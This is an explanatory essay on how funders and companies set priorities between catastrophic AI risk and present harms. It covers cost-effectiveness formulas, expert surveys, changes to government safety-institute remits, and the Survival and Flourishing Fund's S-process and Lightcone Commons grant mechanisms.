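A fund can tell a model to consider both catastrophic risk and present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud or unsafe advice. The model still needs some way to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. The usual method estimates how much harm each project would prevent per dollar:

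score = probability × severity × share of the harm removed ÷ cost

Probability is the chance that the harm happens, and severity is the size of the loss if it does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks by these two terms and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. A research fund also needs the other two terms, because without them it would waste money on a large harm that no affordable project could reduce.

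### Two projects with the same score

Suppose the fund compares two new projects that cost $500,000 each. One would reduce unsafe medical advice from chatbots, which takes 0.05 healthy years (about 18 days) from each of 2 million people every year for ten years. The project would prevent 2% of that loss. The other would lower the chance that AI kills 1 billion people, each with 40 years left to live, from 0.5% to 0.49995%, a relative reduction of 0.01%.

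Unsafe advice: 1 × (2,000,000 × 0.05 × 10) × 0.02 = 20,000 healthy years

Catastrophe: 0.005 × (1,000,000,000 × 40) × 0.0001 = 20,000 healthy years

Both projects save a year of healthy life for every $25 spent. The figures are hypothetical, and modest changes make one project more cost-effective than the other. The table labels each change as a forecast or a value judgement.

| Change to the example | Unsafe advice | Catastrophe | Kind of change |
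|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.25%, not 0.5% | 20,000 | 10,000 | Forecast (probability) |
| The second project cuts that chance by 0.02% of its size, not 0.01% | 20,000 | 40,000 | Forecast (tractability) |
| The fund counts 100 billion future people, whose 70-year lives one such catastrophe in 100 would prevent | 20,000 | 55,000 | Value (future people) |
| The fund gives 1.5 times the weight to poor people, who receive most of the unsafe advice | 30,000 | 20,000 | Value (priority to the worst off) |
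| The fund discounts later benefits by 3% a year, and the catastrophe would come in 20 years | 17,100 | 11,100 | Value (discounting) |
| The fund gives half credit to estimates that nobody can check | 20,000 | 10,000 | Value (distrust of such estimates) |

The value changes also involve forecasts. Giving weight to the future lives a catastrophe would prevent requires a forecast that it would prevent them, as well as a value judgement that they should count. A fund might discount later benefits because it cares less about them, or because it predicts that somebody else will solve the problem in the meantime. It might distrust estimates it can't check because similar ones have proved too high, or because it thinks it owes its donors results they can see.

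Giving priority to the worst off can favour either project. The people who receive unsafe advice may be poorer, but each of them loses half a healthy year over the decade, while each victim of the catastrophe loses 40. A fund that gave extra weight to the largest individual losses would choose the second project.

The first project's estimate would also be easier to check. Researchers could sample chatbot answers after a few years to see whether unsafe advice had fallen by 2%, but nobody could observe the second project's reduction from 0.5% to 0.49995%. If the true reduction were a tenth as large, the second project would save 2,000 healthy years instead of 20,000, and the fund would probably never know.

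The probability is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, using stricter definitions than their own, such as 800 million deaths. If the rest of the example stays the same, that range would give the second project between 400 and 14,000 healthy years.

Choosing healthy years as the unit is a value judgement too. The fund's hiring study would score poorly because unfairly rejecting a job applicant may cause little measurable illness. A fund that measured lost income would rank the study higher, and one that treated discrimination as a violation of rights might refuse to convert it into healthy years or income.

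### Why people put different harms first

People who prioritize catastrophic risks usually stress their severity. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva (2026) quotes both remarks critically in *Whose Safety?*.

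Extinction would end every other problem, so its severity term is very large. To justify giving the next $500,000 to a project on extinction, its supporters also need to show that the money would reduce the risk enough.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* responds that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. This follows if risks are weighed by probability times loss, since a thousandfold larger loss makes up for a thousandfold smaller chance. Some funders would prefer to ignore probabilities below a certain level, but evidence can't determine where to set that level.

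People can put present harms first without denying that a catastrophe is possible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but accepted that it could not rule out catastrophe. Fairness is another reason to put present harms first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a concern about "deferred justice", in which marginalised groups must wait for equal treatment until somebody has dealt with speculative risks.

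Silva goes further, arguing that anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic and that people classify a harm as a catastrophe or as bias depending on who suffers it. For example, most leading AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could escape human control or help with weapons or cyberattacks. Most have no equivalent trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover some discriminatory harm.

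Part of this claim would fit into the formula, because better evidence on how AI worsens racism could raise the severity estimate. A supporter of catastrophe-first funding could reply that the formula counts only the harm a project would prevent, which may be a small part of the harm racism does. That reply doesn't answer Silva's complaint about who chooses the categories. The Global Digital Compact paper makes a related complaint that both camps fail to capture what AI could do to people in the global South.

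Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether present harms and catastrophic risks are separate. The conventional view is that a superintelligent system causes a decisive event that wipes out humanity or permanently limits its future. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative path, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity's survival, but leaves it to later work to estimate how likely this is.

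Accumulation could easily break the tie. The hypothetical catastrophe would destroy 40 billion years of life, so reducing its probability by just one in ten million is worth 4,000 healthy years. If cutting unsafe advice also preserved enough public trust to have that effect, the first project's total would rise to 24,000. But nobody could verify that effect either, so a funder that discounts the second project for relying on an unverifiable estimate should also discount the first project's extra 4,000 years.

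The remaining position is to look for research that serves both aims. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews the research literature and argues for a broad idea of safety that includes practical problems with current systems. Roytburg and Miller point out that the two camps already study similar problems under different names. For instance, ethics researchers work on transparency and safety researchers work on interpretability, and both aim to make opaque systems understandable.

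A project that addresses both problems can save the most healthy years overall without being the best at addressing either. If it prevented 1.2% of the unsafe advice and cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.006% in relative terms, it would save 12,000 healthy years from each, or 24,000 in total. Filtering training data is a plausible example, since developers can use it to remove both weapons information and child sexual abuse material.

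However, methods that reduce one harm can make another worse. Silva cites studies that found toxicity filters and alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. A prioritizer would overrate a filter if it counted the dangerous content the filter blocked but didn't subtract the harmless speech it also blocked.

### Whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms

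Critics of prioritizing catastrophic risks often argue that it takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Researchers have tested the effect on attention more directly than the effect on money.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and some in the UK. Each treatment group read five headlines on one theme (AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits), and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

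Existential-risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The main evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

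This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because a person can worry about one harm without worrying less about the other, but a fund that spends $500,000 on one project can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

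*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that then draw attention away from current harms. It suggests that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

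Conference papers show roughly where researchers have put their effort. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, although their share at the technical conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Safety research therefore did not replace ethics research overall, but the counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without it.

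Work on catastrophe did not account for most of the growth in safety research either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy AI. About 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or attacking models to find their weaknesses. Such work may help prevent a catastrophe, as the fund's interpretability project is meant to. The conferences also leave out much of what companies and institutes publish themselves. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups. A prioritizer that learned what "safety" means from these papers would mostly learn to favour a few technical subjects, and would have few examples of research on either unsafe medical advice or biological weapons.

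Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. About 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When the researchers removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to nearly 90%.

These figures overstate the division. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. People can also read and cite researchers they have never worked with. Still, a fund that found raters by asking one expert to recommend colleagues could easily end up with a panel from one camp. TASTE's raters, for example, judged only technical safety proposals.

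### What expert surveys measure

A fund that used experts' estimates instead of its own would also adopt the survey designers' definitions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area's score was its importance multiplied by its tractability. Researchers rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that $10 million over two years would produce significant progress.

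The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, and tests for deception and similar behaviour came third. Tractability made a large difference to the ranking. Access control had an importance of 4.75, higher than the second-ranked area, but came 44th because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government able to spend $1 billion might reasonably rank the areas differently.

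The main argument for putting catastrophe first is the size of the harm, which the scale doesn't measure. Experts rated only how strongly they agreed that work in an area would reduce harm above the threshold, so an area that would prevent 200 deaths and one that would prevent 200 million could both earn a 5. The threshold also makes it harder for work on harms that kill few people and are hard to price, such as discrimination, to score well.

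The survey's published results include no ratings for research on fairness. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and they rated only categories within their expertise. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They warn that the sample may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness. A system trained on the published ranking would have no scores for these subjects, and if its developers filled the gaps with zeros, the subjects would rank low only because data were missing. Some of the remaining scores are also fragile, since the top area's importance rating came from three people.

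Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. The list included both present harms and catastrophic risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity over the next five years, assuming no new efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

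| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five risks have nearly the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. A fund that ranked them by average severity would have little reason to prefer weapons research to research on false information, while one that considered only the worst outcomes would have a strong reason. The experts also expected practical, cost-effective measures to reduce some dangers more than others, and to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%.

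Even with those measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, which blurs the line between present harms and catastrophic risks. These estimates are far higher than the tournaments' forecasts, partly because the definition of catastrophic harm was much broader and covered financial losses and damage to institutions as well as deaths.

The experts had different priorities. When they were asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27% included. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale did not capture. The rankings may also differ because the experts rated severity only within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

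The thresholds in the two surveys imply different value judgements about deaths relative to money. O'Brien and colleagues pair 100 deaths with $10 billion, or $100 million per death. Saeri and colleagues pair 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Neither team proposed these figures as prices for a life, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent. But a system that merged the two datasets would combine two scales, the first of which gives a death 1,000 times more weight relative to money than the second.

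Other experts have tried to agree on a list without ranking it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. It covers child safety and users' mental health as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It gives societal resilience, meaning society's ability to cope when prevention fails, more prominence than *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) did.

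A list like this lets people with different values cooperate, but it doesn't tell a fund with $500,000 which item to choose. The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, and none of the seven policy areas in its summary is about discrimination. It judges the science on child safety to be comparatively mature and says the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. A prioritizer might therefore give further research on detection tools a low score even though the harm is terrible. That would be reasonable as long as nobody took the low score to mean that the harm was unimportant.

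### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi's respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but expected both to have roughly equal impact if they happened. On these ratings, the public is more concerned about present harms mainly because people think AI is more likely to cause them. The equal impact ratings are harder to interpret. Respondents may not have thought extinction was much worse than widespread bias, or a scale from 1 to 10 may have left them no room to rate it much higher.

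Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They wanted to find messages that mobilise people, and a message can fail to do that even if the danger it describes is real.

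A fund has good reason to ask the public how much they value fair treatment or care about future generations, because these are questions of value. Asking them for the probability of an engineered pandemic would be less useful, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it. A single question about which AI risk is most worrying mixes judgments about facts and values, so the answers can't show which of these people disagree with experts about.

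### How governments redraw the list

Governments can change which problems count as AI safety without any new evidence about the harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. It also announces a new team on criminal misuse and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

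Ministers presented this as a clarification. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change and told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK government (2025) argued that the change met public expectations of such a body and that others were dealing with bias. Critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who is quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

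The new British list favours harms that involve crime or national security over harms such as discrimination, which often come from ordinary, lawful use of a product. Some of the favoured harms, such as fraud and child abuse images, already hurt people, so the list doesn't simply put catastrophe ahead of present harms. Specialisation is defensible if another public body has the money and expertise to study bias. Otherwise, the change leaves a gap in research on bias that a ranking based on the institute's remit would hide.

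The US changed its list in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says the center will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The phrase resembles the fund's policy of giving less credit to estimates that nobody can check. Depending on what an official accepts as a demonstration, this focus could exclude research on both loss of control and slow social harms. The statement also assigns the center to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which serves American developers more directly than it serves users.

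In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, removed the words "Safety Institute" from the name of its research consortium and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium restarted its work on chemical and biological security. It also has a group with "bias" in its name, but that group aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

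An elected government has a claim to set priorities that a company or a panel of researchers lacks, because voters can remove it. But a fund that copies an official list into its rubric also copies later political changes to that list. The fund could measure the effect of those changes by scoring the same proposals under the old and new lists. If the hiring study fell from first place to last, the cause would be the government's change of priorities, since the study and the harm would be the same.

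## How an algorithm combines the judgements of several evaluators

When several people judge a fund's proposals, the size of each grant depends on how the fund combines their judgements. For example, one evaluator might love the interpretability project, another might love the hiring study, and both might quite like the customer-service project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for wealthy donors and mostly supports work on extreme risks from AI, has people judge the applications and uses an algorithm to turn their judgements into recommended amounts.

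### From a curve to a grant

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. For each application, an evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The curve can never rise, so each dollar is valued no more than the one before it.

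The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains. These curves say how much the funder values letting each evaluator direct the next dollar. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves, and then the simulation hands out the money in small steps. In an earlier round each step was $1,000 and worked like this:

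1. The funder gives the next $1,000 to the evaluator who stands highest on the funder's curves at that point.
2. That evaluator gives it to the project that stands highest on their own curves.
3. The software moves along the curves to reflect the money already given, and repeats the process.

The simplest curve is a straight line:

value of the next dollar = a(1 − x/b)

Here a is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the project has already received, and b is the amount at which more money becomes useless. If a is 10 and b is $100,000, the next dollar is worth 5 once the project has $50,000. If the applicants convince the evaluator that they could use $1 million, b rises to $1 million and the next dollar after $50,000 is still worth 9.5. The method therefore tends to reward a credible request for a large sum, which favours organisations that can expand over a researcher who needs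 one salary.

### Champions and shared second choices

Suppose the fund with three projects now has only $100,000 and splits it equally between two evaluators. No project can use more than $100,000. The table shows the value each evaluator places on the first dollar to each project, and the resulting grants to the nearest $100.

| Project | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the fund averages the curves |
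|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 0 | $45,500 | $29,400 |
| Biased hiring tools | 0 | 10 | $45,500 | $29,400 |
| Product reliability | 6 | 6 | $9,100 | $41,200 |

Under the S-process, each evaluator first gives $40,000 to their favourite, whose next dollar is then worth 6, the same as the first dollar to the reliability project. They divide their last $10,000 between the two. Each counts what the other has given, so if both give y dollars to the reliability project, its value falls as if it had received 2y. The two uses stay equally valuable when

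10(1 − (50,000 − y)/100,000) = 6(1 − 2y/100,000)

which makes y about $4,545. Averaging reverses the order. The mean value of the first dollar is 5 for each favourite and 6 for the reliability project, so the shared second choice gets money first and ends up with the largest grant.

The S-process serves researchers who have one enthusiastic supporter, and funders who believe that the best projects often look odd to most experts. A project for a group that most evaluators overlook needs only one evaluator to take it seriously. Averaging favors projects that everyone finds acceptable, which here serves the company and its customers. It also protects people who might be harmed if one enthusiastic evaluator were wrong.

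In this example, averaging gives each evaluator about 11% more total value than the S-process does, measured by their own curves. When one evaluator funds the reliability project, the other benefits too, but the S-process gives the funder no credit for that, so both spend too little on it. The first evaluator could even gain about 2% by pretending to value the project at 0 and leaving the second to pay for it.

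Averaging has a different weakness, which is that it works only if all evaluators use the same scale. If the second evaluator multiplied every score by ten, the S-process would produce the same grants, because it allocates each evaluator's money using only that evaluator's own comparisons. Averaging would give the hiring study $60,200, the reliability project $39,800 and the interpretability project nothing. Funders can adjust for such differences statistically. Heyard, Pina and colleagues used individual reviews and a Bayesian hierarchical model, which can adjust for strict and lenient reviewers, to rank proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie research grants. They compared the model's ranking with the decisions from reviewers' usual consensus meetings.

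The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mixes the two rules. Its software adds a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the equally weighted average of everyone else's. In 2024 it recommended $97,000 for The Future Society and $70,000 for Pour Demain, two policy organisations that no group of human evaluators recommended funding. But it controlled only 9% of the money, and SFF acknowledges that its grants do not represent the average opinion of its evaluators. In the same round, SFF recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, even though two evaluators publicly opposed the grant.

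### The 2026 round

According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is providing $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is providing the other $29.03 million. The total is more than double the top of SFF's estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

The twelve human evaluators worked in three groups, which SFF calls tracks. The Freedom and Fairness tracks began in 2024. They have separate evaluators who focus on those two values, as SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) explains, while the Main Track considers many values together. Every application guaranteed a place goes to all three tracks. The table compares the estimates SFF published before the round with the recommendations.

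| Who recommended the money | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no separate estimate | $10.40m |

The Freedom Track directed more money than the other two tracks combined. The funders' curves determine how much each evaluator directs, so two funders who greatly trusted a single member of that track could have produced most of the difference, even if the evaluators as a group didn't value freedom above fairness. The funders also gave different amounts to the same organizations. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund include $31,000 from Tallinn and $896,000 from Moskovitz for SecureBio, which works on biological threats. They also include $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns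 to halt the development of more powerful AI.

The tracks matter to a proposal like the hiring study. In the 2024 round, 93% of the Fairness Track's money went to nine recipients for which the other two tracks recommended no funding. Some of them might have found support elsewhere if the Fairness Track had not funded them first, but the figure suggests that its evaluators were looking for different work from the other tracks' evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the Fairness Track's three evaluators as Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. The last two wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, which argues that AI safety should include practical problems with current systems. The Main Track's evaluators included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its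 warnings about superintelligent AI. Choosing evaluators is therefore partly a choice between focusing on present harms and focusing on catastrophic risk.

People also narrow the pool of applications before these evaluators draw any curves. A Speculation Grant, a faster award made by one of about 40 people, guarantees that a project will be evaluated. According to Manifund, each of these people controls a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, so an unusual project usually needs a supporter among these grantmakers and then another among the evaluators.

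The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can use the stored curves to calculate how it would allocate a different budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding $5 million and adding $15 million. METR, which tests AI agents on long tasks, would have received $220,000 more with the extra $5 million and $1.21 million more with the extra $15 million. SecureBio would have received $780,000 and $950,000 more. SecureBio would thus have gained more from the first $5 million and METR more from the next $10 million, which a single ranked list would not show. Tallinn's curves for the evaluators did not extend past the first $5 million, so SFF extrapolated them for the other $10 million.

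### Decisions made after the calculation

An evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can give it a value of zero but can't stop another evaluator from funding it. Suppose twelve evaluators each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will support it is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Discussion should lower that figure because evaluators can warn each other. But a rule that requires only one supporter is poor at catching such mistakes, and some organisations want a separate check.

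Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, made such a check in 2026. It reserves the right to refuse to handle grants whose risks it thinks outweigh their benefits, and it does not want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. The check stopped some applications that evaluators had recommended. Manifund reports that in September the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

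Part of the confusion was about a new panel of nine outside organisations, which the company asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) corrects this, stating that the panel's opinions are not binding, and Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake. Evaluators can see how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only the company's staff and the funders can see which organisation gave each one.

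Four of the nine members have agreed to let the company name them. Three of these, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, are also recipients in the 2026 round. Organisations in the field may be the best judges of whether a project would backfire, but they may also compete with it for money or staff. An applicant can't tell whether a rival objected.

The funders can also change their minds after the announcement. On October 3, 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. An earlier Speculation Grant had already been paid out. The decision to withdraw did not come from the evaluators' curves. Funders have always been free to depart from the S-process, so the algorithm's output is advice to them.

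### Lightcone Commons and automated triage

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a newer platform that avoids vetoes on principle. It serves several funders at once and was built by people who had worked on SFF's software. Each funder and evaluator sets a funding order, which specifies what they would pay for first and when they would move on to something else. If two of them want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. A funder with $2 million and another with $1 million who both wanted to give a project $90,000 would pay $60,000 and $30,000. If only the first wanted to give it more, that funder would pay the extra alone.

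This shares costs more fairly, but it still tilts grants towards favourites. In the example with two evaluators and $100,000, it produces the same grants as the S-process. Nobody can block another funder's grant on the platform, although Habryka keeps the right to refuse to process one through the platform's own legal entities. He wants people who disagree strongly to be able to cooperate on projects they both like.

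Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders give on their recommendations. The platform expects roughly $45 million from its first round. If all of it went through evaluators at the full rate, they would earn about $900,000 in total. The fee pays for work that would otherwise be hard to staff. It also gives evaluators a reason to recommend grants instead of saving the money, and to please funders, who decide how much money each evaluator directs. Applicants and the public have no such influence over evaluators' pay.

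According to Manifund, the platform had not published the round's results by November 1, 2026. It had confirmed fifteen evaluators. At least three of them, Soares and the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also been evaluators for SFF. A project that these people undervalue may therefore fare badly on both platforms.

AI may soon help choose which applications evaluators read. The team behind grantmaking.ai is building a public database of projects on existential risk from AI, with comments and endorsements from reviewers. The project began with plans for a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, which large funders often consider too small to be worth assessing. The team hopes that AI will eventually sort incoming applications, warn when an organisation is running out of money, and find projects that match a funder's priorities. Lightcone Commons already imports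 applications from the database.

This kind of triage could help unknown researchers, since a busy evaluator might otherwise never open their applications. But its effect depends on what the AI system predicts. If the system forwarded only the projects with the highest predicted average score, it would keep the reliability project in the earlier example and drop both favourites before any evaluator saw them. A triage system for an S-process would do better to predict whether any individual evaluator would be enthusiastic about an application, and to send it to that evaluator.

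### Models as evaluators

The S-process could accept curves from language models without any change to its mathematics. Models would be much cheaper than human evaluators and could read every application in full. But most models did no better than guessing when choosing between two safety proposals in TASTE, and the S-process also requires evaluators to estimate how much money each project could use.

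The method relies on evaluators who differ. If both evaluators in the example were copies of a model that shared the first evaluator's preferences, the interpretability project would get $62,500, the reliability project $37,500 and the hiring study nothing. Twelve copies would give the same result. Using models from different companies would restore some variety, but perhaps less than one would expect from the number of models, because they may share training data and mistakes.

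Adding many different models creates the opposite problem. If 100 models each had an independent 5% chance of supporting a harmful project, at least one would almost certainly do so. A funder could limit the number of models, give each one only a small budget, or require a second supporter for large grants. Each of these changes would move the process partly back towards consensus.

A funder might instead give one model several sets of instructions, with one putting catastrophic risk first and another putting present harms first. In Thelwall and colleagues' experiment with sociology articles, hostile instructions lowered scores more than supportive ones raised them. The S-process would limit the effect of hostile instructions because a zero from one evaluator doesn't reduce what another gives, whereas under averaging it would lower the project's score.

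Someone would still have to choose the models, their instructions and how much money each one directs. In an earlier SFF round, Tallinn picked candidates with a range of views and chose the final group partly at random. Lightcone Commons lets funders bring their own evaluators, so a funder could presumably bring a model trained on their past grants. This would serve the funder's wishes well, but it would remove the chance of an independent evaluator arguing for something the funder had never considered.

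The choice of model also brings in the interests of the company that made it. SFF's human evaluators declare conflicts of interest and can't fund an organisation if the group decides they have a conflict. An equivalent rule would stop a model from judging research on its own developer's products. But much alignment research tests models from the few leading companies, and a single proposal may test models from all of them. Under a strict rule, no leading model could judge that proposal, so the funder would need human evaluators or an independently trained model for some of the research that matters most to those companies.

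## Commercial aims in the choice of AI and alignment research

A company that ranks its own research has no outside funder to satisfy. It chooses the candidate projects, the measure of success and the computing budget, and it decides what to publish. Commercial aims can influence each of these decisions even if profit is not a stated criterion in the ranking.

### Where commercial aims enter

Suppose a company that sells AI hiring tools draws its candidate projects from the problems its customers report. Employers will report crashes and wrong answers. Rejected applicants aren't customers and may not know the tool exists, so a study of biased rejections would never enter the ranking, even though nobody decided against it.

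The success metric can include a commercial limit as well as a goal. A company might look for the method that most reduces harmful answers without making the model any less useful. This limit protects customers as well as revenue, but it excludes a method that would remove nearly all harmful answers while making the model slightly less useful.

The split of computing between safety and other research may matter more than the order of projects within safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate, which covers one week, July 13 to 20. A prioritizer that ranked safety projects only against each other would leave the other 94% of research computing where it was. The 6% figure doesn't show that Anthropic neglects safety, because many safety experiments need far less computing than training a new model does.

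Companies also control what outsiders learn. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Withholding this evidence protects Anthropic's lead, and may also protect the public if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. Either way, a prioritizer trained on published research would lack this evidence.

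### How far safety and profit overlap

Companies have commercial reasons to work on many safety problems, but the reasons are stronger for some than for others.

| Safety problem | Example | Why a company would pay for research | Where that reason weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and obedience | An assistant invents facts or ignores instructions | Customers pay for work they can trust | Customers may like a fault, such as flattery |
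| Misuse that brings liability | A user gets help with fraud | Lawsuits and new regulation are expensive | Nobody can trace the crime to one company's model |
| Harms borne by outsiders | A hiring tool marks down some groups | Courts, journalists or staff may object | The people harmed don't buy the product and can't easily prove the cause |
| Findings that argue for delay | A test suggests that nobody could control the next model | A disaster would hurt the company too | A rival may release its model first |

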